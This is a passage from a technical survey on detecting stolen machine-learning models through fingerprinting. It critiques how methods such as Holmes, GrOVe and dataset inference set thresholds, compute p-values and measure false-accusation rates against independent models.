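For each selected image, without the added pattern, Holmes subtracts the poisoned model's probabilities from those of the model under examination. Suppose a suspect gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on two images, and the poisoned model gives it 0.94 on the first and 0.60 on the second, so the differences are 0.01 and 0.35. The first image is easy for any competent model, so a high probability there means little, but a high probability on the second may reflect something specific to the protected model's training. A classifier learns to distinguish the protected model's differences from the benign model's, and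 the owner tests a suspect by pooling the classifier's judgements on 100 images.

The benign model gives the classifier an example of a model that is similar to the protected model but not a copy of it. Dataset inference has no such example. The benign model shares the protected model's starting point and half its data, which makes it a very close example in that respect, but it is only one model.

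In the main tests, Holmes detected all six kinds of stolen model and did not flag the independent models, which had p-values of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Dataset inference wrongly flagged both independent models as stolen, with p-values of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Three further tests of Holmes on CIFAR-10 with other architectures also produced no false accusations, and the lowest p-value for an independent model was 0.29.

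These independent models were not especially difficult to clear of theft. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a related public model on TinyImages, a different image dataset. For ImageNet, they used 200 classes that the protected model had not been fine-tuned on, so the independent model was trained for a different task. They did not report how Holmes performed on the separate halves of CIFAR-10, which would have been the most direct test of its central claim.

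The margin on CIFAR-10 was also narrow. Holmes measures how much higher the classifier scores "protected" than "not protected", on a scale from −1 to 1. A copy trained on the protected model's labels averaged 0.05, and the independent model averaged −0.03. A small upward shift in the independent model's score could therefore lead to a false accusation.

Changes to Holmes lowered the independent model's p-value. It fell to 10⁻¹⁵ without the poisoned shadow model, to 10⁻¹⁰ without the benign one, to 10⁻⁷ when the benign model trained on all the private data, and to 10⁻¹³ when Holmes used the images that the protected model had learned worst. These results support the design, since each part evidently helps to prevent false accusations. They also mean that an owner needs several independent models just to choose the settings.

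### Comparing graph networks node by node

In a graph neural network, the single example can be a node, such as one paper in a citation network. The model represents each node by an *embedding*, a vector that summarises the node and its neighbours. *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) compares the embeddings that the protected and suspect models give to the same node. GNNFingers instead judges all of a model's answers together.

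For each node, GrOVe subtracts one embedding from the other, squares each entry, and passes the result to a small classifier that decides whether the embeddings are similar. If the classifier labels more than half the nodes similar, GrOVe classifies the suspect as stolen. Waheed and colleagues first tried a simple threshold on the distance between embeddings, but the distances for stolen and independent models overlapped. The trained classifier separated the two kinds of model much better. It typically labeled about 90% of the nodes similar for a stolen model and about 10% for an independent one, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered.

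For each protected model, Waheed and colleagues trained the classifier on three independent and two stolen models, then tested it on 27 new independent models and 18 new stolen ones. Their choice of data made the test demanding, because they trained the independent models on exactly the same nodes as the protected model and the stolen models on other nodes, using embeddings that the protected model returned. Some of the independent models also had the protected model's architecture.

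| Dataset | False-positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (products bought together) | 3.4% | 0.5% to 6.3% |
| ACM (research papers) | 2.2% | 0% to 4.4% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.2% | 0% to 0.4% |
| CiteSeer, DBLP and Coauthor | 0% | – |

The false-negative rate was zero on all six datasets, whether the thief knew the links between the nodes or had to estimate them. The detector began to miss stolen copies once the thief had pruned 20% to 30% of their weights. Adding pruned copies to the classifier's training data largely fixed this for pruning of up to 40%. With this added data, the false-positive rate fell to 1.4% on Amazon and to zero on ACM, but rose to 0.7% on PubMed.

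These results are stronger evidence about the risk of falsely accusing innocent developers than a test on a single control model would be. The main gap is in architecture, because the independent models in the test had the same three architectures as the models in the classifier's training set. The reported rates are also averages, so they do not show whether models with the protected model's own architecture caused most of the errors.

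GrOVe probably avoids the problem of common features because embeddings contain a lot of arbitrary detail. Two independently trained networks may extract the same information about a paper but store it in different positions in the vector, since ordinary training doesn't fix the order. A thief who trains a copy to reproduce the protected model's embeddings also copies that order. Because GrOVe relies on this order, a thief who can alter the copy's output can easily evade it, for instance by rearranging the entries of every embedding in the same way, which leaves the distances between nodes unchanged. Waheed and colleagues therefore have a trusted third party inspect the suspect model for added layers.

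These tests also favored GrOVe because the stolen copies were trained to match the same embeddings that it compares. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a copy that imitates the original less closely. Services that return only probabilities or labels are also a problem, because they don't expose the embeddings.

*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with a method that works on either embeddings or labels. It selects nodes near the protected model's decision boundary and measures how well the suspect's outputs match the protected model's on those nodes, without training a classifier. The owner therefore doesn't need the reference models that GrOVe requires, but still needs independent models to set a threshold. The paper defines an independent model as one trained on unrelated datasets, which is a much easier case than GrOVe's independent models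 with identical training data.

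## From a score to an accusation

Most of the detectors described so far produce a number, such as a matching rate, a verifier's score or the cosine between two vectors. To turn that number into an accusation, the owner must set a threshold and know how often an honest developer's model would reach it.

### Three threshold rules

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three rules that a judge in an ownership dispute can use to set the threshold. The judge trains several independent models, makes several extracted copies of a protected model, and scores them all. The *independent* rule sets the threshold at the highest score of any independent model, the *extracted* rule at the lowest score of any copy, and the *mixed* rule at the average score of both groups.

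Suppose five independent models score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, and five copies score 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. A suspect scores 0.60.

| Rule | Threshold | Verdict on the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.40 | stolen |
| Mixed | 0.55 | stolen |
| Extracted | 0.70 | not stolen |

The independent rule catches almost every copy, but a new honest model may well score above the old ones. The extracted rule makes false accusations less likely, but a thief can escape by altering a copy until its score drops below the threshold. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice.

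A plain average depends on how many models of each kind the judge happens to have. If the judge added ten more independent models with the same average score as the first five, the mixed threshold would fall from 0.55 to 0.385, and the honest model that scored 0.40 would count as stolen. The mixed thresholds that Liu and colleagues report avoid this problem because they all lie exactly halfway between the other two thresholds. In the example, the halfway point is also 0.55.

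The choice of rule can change the threshold a great deal. For the fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues obtained thresholds of 28%, 57.5% and 87%. For dataset inference, the order of the thresholds was reversed on all three of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, the highest independent score was 90.0 and the lowest extracted score was 72.8, on a normalised scale, so no threshold could separate the two groups. A judge using the extracted rule, supposedly the safest for honest developers, would accuse at least one of the judge's own independent models.

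### A t-test on twenty fingerprints

Peng and colleagues use a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold. They take 20 fingerprints of the suspect model and measure the similarity of each to the protected model. They then compare these similarities with those of fingerprints from independent models, using a *two-sample t-test*. A common form of the test calculates

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s²ₓ/n + s²ᵧ/m),

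where x̄ and ȳ are the average similarities of the suspect and of the independent models, sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations, and n and m are the numbers of fingerprints. A large t means that the averages differ by much more than the variation between fingerprints would explain.

The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the suspect's average similarity is lower than that of the independent models. The p-value is calculated for the borderline case in which the two averages are equal. If the p-value is below 0.05, the owner claims that the model is stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The test rejected the null hypothesis for every extracted copy, and the paper's abstract reports detection with confidence above 99.99%.

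That confidence is about the suspect's average similarity and does not establish that the model is stolen. The 20 fingerprints are repeated measurements of one model, so they show how much its similarity varies from one set of images to another. A tiny p-value therefore means that the difference from the reference models would probably persist with new images. It does not show how often models that were not stolen differ that much.

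Peng and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 illustrate the problem. Independent ResNet34s had an average similarity of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.016, and independent GoogLeNets had an average of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Suppose an owner took 20 reference fingerprints from ResNet34s only, and the suspect was a typical honest GoogLeNet. If the standard deviations describe the variation between fingerprints, t would be about 6.6 and the p-value about one in a million. With 80 fingerprints on each side instead of 20, t would double, although the owner would have learned nothing more about honest developers. In the actual experiment, the GoogLeNets had an average p-value of 0.69, so the reference fingerprints evidently had a higher average similarity than 0.05.

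A broader reference set would help, but the test would still compare the suspect with the *average* independent model. If independent models are spread evenly around that average, half of them lie above it. With enough fingerprints, the test would reject the null hypothesis for nearly all of that half. Dataset inference, which gave tiny p-values to independent models, has a similar weakness.

Peng and colleagues ran each test 30 times and reported the average p-value. The lowest average for independent models was 0.157, for VGG networks on TinyImageNet. This is well above 0.05, but an average doesn't show how many of the tests fell below 0.05. If the p-value were 0.01 in six of the 30 tests and 0.19 in the other 24, the average would be about 0.15, yet a fifth of the tests would have led to an accusation. Even that fifth would not be the false-positive rate, which is the share of independent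 models that are wrongly accused.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, address part of this problem. They compare candidate teachers, the models from which a suspect language model might have been distilled, and measure how much more the suspect favours the leading candidate's answers than the runner-up's. They note that with about 200 prompts, even a negligible margin can be statistically significant for a model that was not distilled. They therefore test whether the margin exceeds a threshold, set using models of known origin, rather than zero. This prevents accusations based on trivial differences. But the p-value still accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It treats the threshold as exact, although calibrating on other models would have produced a different one.

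### Ranking the suspect among honest models

The alternative is to treat each model as one observation. The owner gives every independent reference model a single score, perhaps averaged over many fingerprints, and does the same for the suspect. If *k* of the *n* reference models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1).

To see why, suppose the suspect is honest and is effectively one more draw from the population that supplied the n reference models. It is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 honest models. Its chance of ranking first is 1/(n + 1), and its chance of ranking in the top three is 3/(n + 1). Ties can only make the p-value larger.

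The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(n + 1), reached when the suspect outscores every reference model. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 independent models, 0.02 takes 49, 0.01 takes 99 and 0.001 takes 999. Extra fingerprints make each model's score more precise, but they do not lower this limit. In the earlier example, the suspect outscored all five independent models, so its p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The independent rule that classified it as stolen would falsely accuse about one honest developer in six.

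The reference models in the ranking must not be ones used to train the detector. The detector learns to give low scores to the independent models it is trained on, so a new independent model could outrank them all just because it is new. An owner who has 49 independent models and uses ten for training has only 39 left to rank, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.025.

### A test with fifty models on each side

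*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a preliminary study of distillation inference, applies this ranking to language models. The protected model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained 50 distilled reference models on the protected model's written reasoning for a set of 500 questions, and 50 independent ones on reference answers to the same set. Each model's training data covered a random half of the questions.

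The detector measures how well a model predicts the protected model's reasoning, for instance by the average log-probability that it gives to each token. For every question *i*, the auditor fits one normal distribution to the values from the distilled models and another to those from the independent models. If a suspect's value is *g*, its evidence on that question is

λᵢ = log [ p(g | distilled) / p(g | independent) ],

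which is positive if the value is more typical of a distilled model. The suspect's score is the sum of λᵢ over all the questions. To score a reference model in the same way, the auditor leaves it out when fitting the distributions for its own group.

Single questions barely distinguished the two groups, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67. The sums separated them completely, and Chen and Du report a true-positive rate of 1.0 at a significance level of 0.02. With 50 independent models the smallest p-value is 1/51, or 0.0196. The next is 2/51, or 0.039, so an accusation at this level requires the suspect to outscore all 50. (Their rule requires a p-value strictly below 0.02, which 49 models would just fail to provide.)

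Chen and Du also report a false-positive rate of 0.020 with 50 models per group and 0.200 with five. These figures provide little information about the detector, because Chen and Du tested each independent model against a threshold set without that model. If that threshold is the highest score among the remaining models, only the top-scoring model exceeds its threshold. Any detector that gives the models different scores would then have an estimated rate of one in 50, or one in five.

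The setting was also favourable, because the auditor knew questions that the suspect had been trained on, and the suspects went through the same training procedure as the reference models. Chen and Du name both as limitations. Another limitation is that they report no test on honest models trained on some other model's reasoning. Such a model might predict step-by-step solutions better than one trained on reference answers, whoever wrote the solutions, so its score could fall within the range of the distilled models' scores.

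### Comparing the suspect with control models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) keeps the suspect fixed and compares its resemblance to the protected model with its resemblance to *control models*, similar models that it cannot have been derived from. The tester gives all the models the same incomplete sentences and counts how often the suspect's next token matches that of each other model.

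The tester uses a *z-test*, which compares two proportions, to check whether the suspect matches the protected model more often than it matches each control. The tester declares the suspect derived only if every one of these tests is significant, with stricter significance levels to allow for the number of comparisons. The overall level is 5%, but the randomness in these tests again comes from the prompts. Even an honest suspect will resemble one model more than the others. If the protected model and nine controls were equally likely to be the closest, the protected model would be closest for one honest suspect in ten, and enough prompts would make its lead significant.

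The experiments support this. On a benchmark of 531 small models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 lowered *precision*, the share of positive verdicts that were correct, from 95% to 92%. It also raised the share of derived models that the tester detected from 56% to 77%. Nikolić and colleagues explain that with more prompts, the tester starts to detect similarities between unrelated models.

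In these tests the tester could name any base model as the parent. When it only had to confirm or reject a parent named in advance, precision was close to 100%, because a false accusation required the tester to favour that particular wrong model. But the researchers mostly picked the wrong parents at random, whereas a real owner is more likely to accuse a model that already looks similar to their own.

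### Which honest models count

A p-value computed from independent reference models is valid only if those models resemble the honest suspects an owner will face. If the reference models are all small networks trained from scratch, the p-value does not apply to an honest developer who fine-tuned a large public model. Adding more small networks would lower the smallest possible p-value without correcting the mismatch.

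Nikolić and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about their controls. If the protected model writes computer code and the controls are general language models, any other coding model will look suspiciously close to it. When the researchers drew only four controls at random from the more varied of their two benchmarks, precision fell below 10%, compared with 55% for four from a more uniform set of general-purpose models. They say they can't derive a bound on such errors and have to measure them.

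An owner can check the assumption by calculating p-values for honest models that weren't used in the calibration. About 5% of them should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. *Watermark Basins* (2026) did this for a watermark that survives distillation, using 65 held-out combinations of model and sampling temperature, and found that the actual and intended false-accusation rates agreed. The check covers only the kinds of model in the held-out set, and because some combinations are the same model at different temperatures, they represent fewer than 65 developers.

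Watermarks can also avoid the need for thousands of models. The owner marks a model with a secret key, so a test can rank the score for the real key among the scores for random keys. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) uses 1,999 random keys, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,000. But this p-value accounts only for the random choice of key, and honest models tend to respond similarly to any given key. One key in the study flagged 18 of 30 unmarked models. A fingerprint's fixed queries could fail in the same way, since one unlucky set could falsely flag many honest models.

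### Screening many suspects

An owner who tests every rival product needs a stricter standard than one who tests a single suspect. At a significance level of 0.02, testing 100 honest models leads to two false accusations on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 87%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 100 suspects at 5%, each p-value must be 0.0005 or less, which requires 1,999 independent models. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows for a related ranking test that *n* reference models can support at most δ(n + 1) tests at an overall risk of δ. Chen and Du's 50 models would be enough for two suspects at 5%. *Holm's method*, which Nikolić and colleagues use for their controls, relaxes the limit after each p-value that passes. The smallest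 p-value must still pass the full Bonferroni limit, so a first accusation requires as many models as before.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* has a more modest aim. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of honest models among the accused. The owner sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ r·q / m,

where q is the permitted share, then flags the *r* suspects with the smallest p-values. With 100 suspects, 50 reference models and q = 0.05, even the smallest possible p-value of 0.0196 passes only at rank 40 or above. The procedure therefore flags either at least 40 suspects or none.

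The p-values are also dependent, because they are all calculated from the same reference models. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) points this out for a similar test. If the reference models happen to score unusually low, every suspect looks more suspicious. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit still holds under suitable kinds of positive dependence, but only on average over many screenings, so a single screening with an unlucky reference set could produce many false accusations.

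*The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends Holm's method for confirmatory claims and Benjamini–Hochberg for screening, where some false positives are tolerable. A public accusation is a confirmatory claim. The correction should also count informal tests. If an owner looks over 100 products and formally tests only the one that seems most familiar, the correction should still be for 100 tests.

The same problem arises when an investigator compares one suspect with many possible sources. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* that existing methods linked more unrelated models to a source as the list of candidates grew. Their method, which tests the candidates jointly, was much less affected. However, its main guarantee limits the chance of leaving out a true source, not the chance of naming an unrelated one.

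Yang and colleagues treat a positive fingerprint result as preliminary evidence that should prompt either further tests, such as additional queries, or a decision by a third party. New queries can expose a result that depended on peculiarities of the first set, but they cannot rule out that two independently trained models generally resemble each other. To rule that out, the owner would need other evidence, such as the suspect's training records or logs of who queried the protected model.

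## Measuring the false-positive rate on independent models

To find out how often a detector wrongly identifies a model as stolen, researchers run it on models they know to be independent and count how many it flags. The rate they measure depends heavily on which models they choose, and its precision depends on how many they test.

### Independent models that resemble the protected one

A fair test measures the false-positive rate on independent models that were not used to train the scorer or set the threshold, because a detector is less likely to wrongly flag models it was trained or calibrated on than new ones.

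The test should also include models that resemble the protected one for innocent reasons. An honest developer might have:

- trained on the same data as the owner, such as a public image collection
- chosen the same architecture
- fine-tuned the same pretrained model
- distilled the same third-party model, with permission
- modified the finished model as a thief might, for example by pruning it to fit on a phone

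Whether a model trained on the same data as the owner's model is innocent depends on what the owner claims. Waheed and colleagues distinguish a claim to the model from a claim to the dataset. A detector that cannot tell apart two models trained on the same data may still support a claim to the dataset, but it will falsely accuse independently trained models when the owner claims the model.

The test is harder still when independent models share a pretrained base with the protected model. Dataset inference wrongly flagged every independent model that Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned from public networks on similar data. *IrisFP* reports an AUC of 0.887 for a protected model fine-tuned from a pretrained vision transformer, a type of image network. But the independent models in its test set were convolutional networks trained from scratch, so none shared the transformer's pretrained base or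 architecture.

Two models distilled from the same third-party teacher can inherit the same mistakes and so resemble each other, even though neither developer copied the other's model. None of the test sets in the table below appears to include such a pair.

### FingerBench and its mirror models

Yang and Lai (2023), in *NaturalFinger*, built FingerBench, a test set of 154 CIFAR-10 classifiers that covers the last item on the list. The 63 stolen models in it are the protected model, a ResNet18, and 62 copies. Yang and Lai made the copies by fine-tuning, pruning, adding noise to the weights, adversarial training, distillation, and Knockoff, an extraction attack that uses images from a similar dataset.

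They then trained a second ResNet18 on different images and applied all the same modifications to it. This produced 63 *mirror* models, one innocent counterpart for each stolen model. The remaining 28 independent models are 14 networks with other architectures and 14 distilled models, apparently made by distilling each of those networks into a ResNet18.

Mirror models can reveal errors that don't show up with ordinary independent models. Suppose pruning makes networks less confident, and a detector has learned to treat low confidence as a sign of theft. The detector will appear accurate if all the pruned models in the test are stolen, but if half of them are innocent, it will flag those too.

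Yang and Lai tested how adversarial training affects their own method, which uses natural-looking generated images as queries, and an older one called MetaFinger. As they increased the share of adversarial examples in training, the stolen models matched the protected model less often and the mirror models matched it more often. An honest developer who makes a model more robust could therefore make it match somebody else's more often. With MetaV, the stolen models' score fell to zero, so the detector would have missed them.

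Yang and Lai compared the methods overall using the same threshold-averaged measure as Pan and colleagues. MetaV scored 0.78, and Yang and Lai's method scored 0.91. MetaV had scored 0.86 in its original test on skin lesions, but the drop cannot be attributed to the mirror models alone, because this time MetaV was trained with 16 reference models instead of about 70.

FingerBench has two weaknesses as a test of false accusations. All 63 mirror models descend from a single independent network, so they test how modifications affect one honest developer's model, but not how models from different honest developers vary. Yang and Lai also used one half of the CIFAR-10 training images for the stolen models and the other half for the independent ones, so a detector might partly be recognising which half a model was trained on rather than whether it was stolen. An independent model trained on the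 protected model's half would expose this, but FingerBench has none.

### What zero false positives proves

Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is p, and a researcher tests it on n independent models drawn at random from the models that honest suspects might have. The probability that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

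p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a detector flags none of 35 independent models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 8%. If the true rate were higher than this, the detector would flag none of the models less than one time in twenty. With 100 models, the bound is about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs 2,995 independent models with no false positives, or about 4,700 with one.

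The last column of the table gives the bound on the false-positive rate that each test set could support if the detector flagged no independent models. Some detectors did flag independent models, so the column shows a best case, not a measured result.

| Test | Stolen models | Independent models | Shared with the protected model | Bound if none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard, by Cao and colleagues | 15 | 80 | data, architecture | 3.7% |
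| MetaV, by Pan and colleagues, each task | about 35 | about 35 | data, architecture | 8.2% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 35 | 35 | some data | 8.2% |
| Peng and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 115 | 115 | some data | 2.6% |
| GrOVe, by Waheed and colleagues, each protected model | 18 | 27 | data, architecture | 10.5% |
| FingerBench, by Yang and Lai | 63 | 91 | architecture, modifications | 3.2% |
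| DeepCore, by Sun and colleagues | 80 | 21 | data, architecture | 13.3% |
| LiteGuard, by Yang and colleagues | 91 | 100 | architecture | 3.0% |
| *IrisFP* | 120 | 120 | architecture | 2.5% |

The fourth column lists features that at least some of the independent models share with the protected one, as far as the papers describe them. The tests of MOVE and Holmes used one independent model per dataset. When a single model produces no false accusation, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is still 95%, so the test barely narrows the range of possible rates.

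Even one false positive raises the upper bound considerably. When Sun and colleagues retested the universal-perturbation method, it flagged one of 21 independent models, which gives a measured rate of 5% and an upper bound of about 21%.

The formula also applies when the threshold is chosen after the test, as in MetaV. If an owner sets the threshold just above the highest score among n independent models, the probability that more than a share p of all honest models score above it is again at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With about 35 models, the bound is still 8%.

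### Assuming a distribution instead of collecting models

Some researchers avoid needing thousands of models by assuming a shape for the distribution of independent models' scores. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* describes a method that measures how often each of a set of language models known to be unrelated to the protected model agrees with it. The method treats these agreement rates as samples from a normal distribution and uses the distribution's mean and standard deviation to choose the threshold.

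Fitting a normal distribution to the scores of a handful of independent models can give a very low nominal false-positive rate, but that rate depends on an assumption about scores more extreme than any observed. Suppose an owner has ten independent models and sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above their mean score, which should falsely flag one independent model in a thousand. Ten models give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so the expected false-positive rate is about 0.8%, eight times the intended rate, even if the scores are normally distributed. The true rate could be much higher if a few independent models have unusually high scores, for instance because they share a pretrained base with the protected model.

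### Models that differ only in their random seed

The bounds above treat every independent model as a separate piece of evidence. But researchers usually build large test sets by training the same few architectures with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

*IrisFP* uses 120 independent models, 20 for each of six architectures. They differ in their seeds and in settings such as the learning rate. For MetaV's test on warfarin doses, Pan and colleagues trained 60 relevant independent models, but these were 20 versions each of three networks that differed only in the number of layers.

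Models with the same architecture and training data may get similar scores. In the CIFAR-10 test by Peng and colleagues, independent GoogLeNets were on average much more similar to the protected model than independent ResNet34s, although the two architectures hardly differed on TinyImageNet. Where architecture affects the score, a detector that clears one independent GoogLeNet will probably clear the next, so the second result adds less information than the first.

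Survey statisticians correct for this with the *effective sample size*. For groups of m models, it is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two models in the same group. If ρ is 0, the 120 models count in full. If it is 0.1, they are worth about 41 separate models, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 2.5% to 7%. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 11, and the bound is 23%. In the extreme case where all 20 models of an architecture always get the same verdict, there are only six observations, and the bound is 39%. None of the papers in the table reports this correlation, although any of them with several models per architecture could estimate it.

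Retraining a model with different random seeds shows how much the score varies for one developer. To learn how much it varies across models from different honest developers, a researcher also has to vary the data sources, the pretrained base, the training software and the labeling method.

Some evidence from a related problem suggests that the variety of reference models matters more than their number. Yang and colleagues tested how the reference models affect AnaFP, their method for calculating how far from the decision boundary a query should lie. The AUC hardly changed once they had more than six models of each kind, stolen and independent. But it was 0.912 with the least varied reference models and 0.957 with their usual, more varied ones. They changed the variety of both kinds together, so the test does not show which kind was responsible.

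### How a high AUC can hide false accusations

Another drawback of the AUC, besides not depending on a threshold, is that it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. An owner who will accept a rate of at most 5% cares about one twentieth of that range, and performance in that range can change the AUC by no more than 0.05.

Two detectors with the same AUC can lead to very different numbers of false accusations. Suppose each is tested on 100 stolen and 100 independent models. Detector A ranks 90 stolen models above all the independent ones and the other ten below them. Detector B ranks ten independent models above all the stolen ones and the other 90 below them. Both have an AUC of 0.90, because the stolen model scores higher in 90% of the possible pairs of one stolen and one independent model. The owner can catch 90 thieves with detector A without accusing anybody innocent,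 but would have to accuse ten innocent developers to catch any thieves with detector B.

Real detectors show smaller differences of the same kind. *SELF* compares weight-based fingerprints on LeaFBench, a collection of language models for testing fingerprints. A version of HuRef and the paper's own method had nearly equal AUCs, 0.987 and 0.986. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, that version of HuRef missed 11% of the related models, while *SELF*'s method missed 2%.

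An overall AUC can also average easy cases with impossible ones. In *IrisFP*, the ADV-TRA method had an AUC of 0.799 for copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over six kinds of modification. For copies that had gone through adversarial training, the AUC was 0.025, meaning an independent model scored higher than such a copy 97.5% of the time. An owner who lowered the threshold far enough to catch most of these copies would also accuse the developers of almost all independent models.

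For this reason *IrisFP* adds two measures. One is the share of stolen models caught when the false-positive rate is at most 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. The other is the share of independent models cleared when the owner misses at most 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of stolen models. ADV-TRA did well on the first measure but badly on the second, as one would expect if a minority of the stolen models score below nearly all the independent models.

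Even so, a false-positive rate of 1% is close to the lowest that can be measured with 120 independent models. At that rate only one of them can be flagged, so the result depends on the second-highest score. If one model in 120 is flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 3.9%.

### Few suspects are thieves

The share of flagged models that are innocent matters more to an accused developer than the false-positive rate. That share also depends on how common theft is among the suspect models.

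Suppose an owner tests 10,000 models, of which 100 are stolen, and the detector catches 95% of the stolen ones:

| False-positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

Published tests make detectors look much better because they usually contain about as many stolen models as independent ones. With 100 of each and a false-positive rate of 5%, the same detector would make 95 correct accusations and five false ones. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which tests a detector on 100 positive and 100 negative cases, acknowledges that the real proportions may differ.

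Even if a classifier flags none of 100 independent models, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, only about a quarter of the accusations in this example would be correct.

Owners can make accusations more reliable by using other evidence to choose which models to test. If an owner tests only models whose developers sent suspicious numbers of queries, perhaps half of those models are stolen. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate is then right in 95% of its accusations. This assumes that the other evidence is unrelated to how similar the models are. An owner who chooses models because their answers resemble its own model's will select the independent models most likely to be falsely flagged. Peng and colleagues, whose detector had an AUC of 1.0 on two datasets, advise owners to collect further evidence to guard against the remaining false positives.

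### A test of whether complicated detectors are needed

Godinot and colleagues compared existing methods with a rule so simple that any detector ought to beat it. They began by dividing fingerprinting into three steps that researchers can combine freely:

- *Query sampling* selects the inputs. They may be random ordinary inputs, adversarial examples, inputs that the protected model gets wrong, or variations on a single image.
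- *Representation* turns the answers into a fingerprint. It can consist of the answers themselves, a comparison between the answers to two related inputs, or a table of similarities between all the answers.
- *Detection* compares two fingerprints, either with a fixed measure of distance or with a trained classifier. Both need fingerprints from unrelated models to set the threshold.

They split four methods (IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME) into parts in this way and recombined the parts into about 100 new methods. ModelDiff measures how much a model's output changes between an image and an adversarial version of it. SAC records the similarity between a model's outputs for different inputs. ZestOfLIME creates variations of an image by changing whole patches of it.

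Under the simple rule, the owner picks an input that the protected model misclassifies, sends it to the suspect, and makes an accusation if the suspect gives the same wrong label. The reasoning is that each model should make its own mistakes, even though correct answers are alike. Godinot and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

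#### How often the rule clears an honest model

An unmodified copy always gives the same wrong label, so the rule always detects it. For an honest model, the lower bound given earlier follows from counting disagreements. Suppose the protected model is right on 90% of inputs, the suspect is right on 92%, and they disagree on 15%. When they disagree and the protected model is right, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most 8% of inputs. So they disagree and the protected model is wrong on at least 7% of inputs. Since the protected model is wrong on 10% of inputs, a query drawn from its mistakes clears the honest model with a probability of at least 0.7.

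Counting the mistakes that the two models share gives a stronger result. Each shared mistake is part of the suspect's 8%, so it leaves fewer inputs on which only the suspect is wrong. If the models make the same mistake on a share s of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10% + 8% − 2s. Since they disagree on 15%, s is at most 1.5%, and a query clears the honest model with probability at least 0.85.

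To make the test more reliable, the owner can repeat it with other misclassified inputs and take a majority vote. If an honest model repeats 30% of the owner's model's mistakes, the highest share that the original bound allows, a vote over 25 queries falsely accuses it about 2% of the time. These probabilities describe the random choice of queries for one pair of models, so they don't measure the share of honest developers that the test would accuse.

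If the two models had the same accuracies but disagreed on only 6% of inputs, the honest model could repeat 60% of the protected model's mistakes. A vote over 25 queries would then wrongly flag it as stolen about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 queries about 98% of the time, because extra queries make the wrong verdict more consistent.

#### Results by type of theft

Godinot and colleagues tested the methods on two existing benchmarks. ModelReuse contains classifiers for flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench contains classifiers for CIFAR-10. With 100 queries and a false-positive rate of at most 5%, every method detected all the exact and fine-tuned copies. They also detected all the quantised copies, except for random queries, which detected 93%. The table shows the more difficult cases.

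| Method | Adapted to new data | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Adversarial extraction from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary inputs | 48% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 78% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| SAC | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Shared mistakes | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

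On leaked models, the simple rule matched or nearly matched the best method. On extracted models, only SAC did better, and SAC also queries inputs that the protected model gets wrong. Godinot and colleagues conclude that most tasks in these benchmarks are solved and that researchers need harder ones.

Detecting models extracted from labels remains an unsolved problem. The rule detects 46% of these copies, and the permitted false-positive rate is high for a public accusation. If one suspect in 100 had been extracted this way and the rest were innocent, only about 8% of the accusations would be correct.

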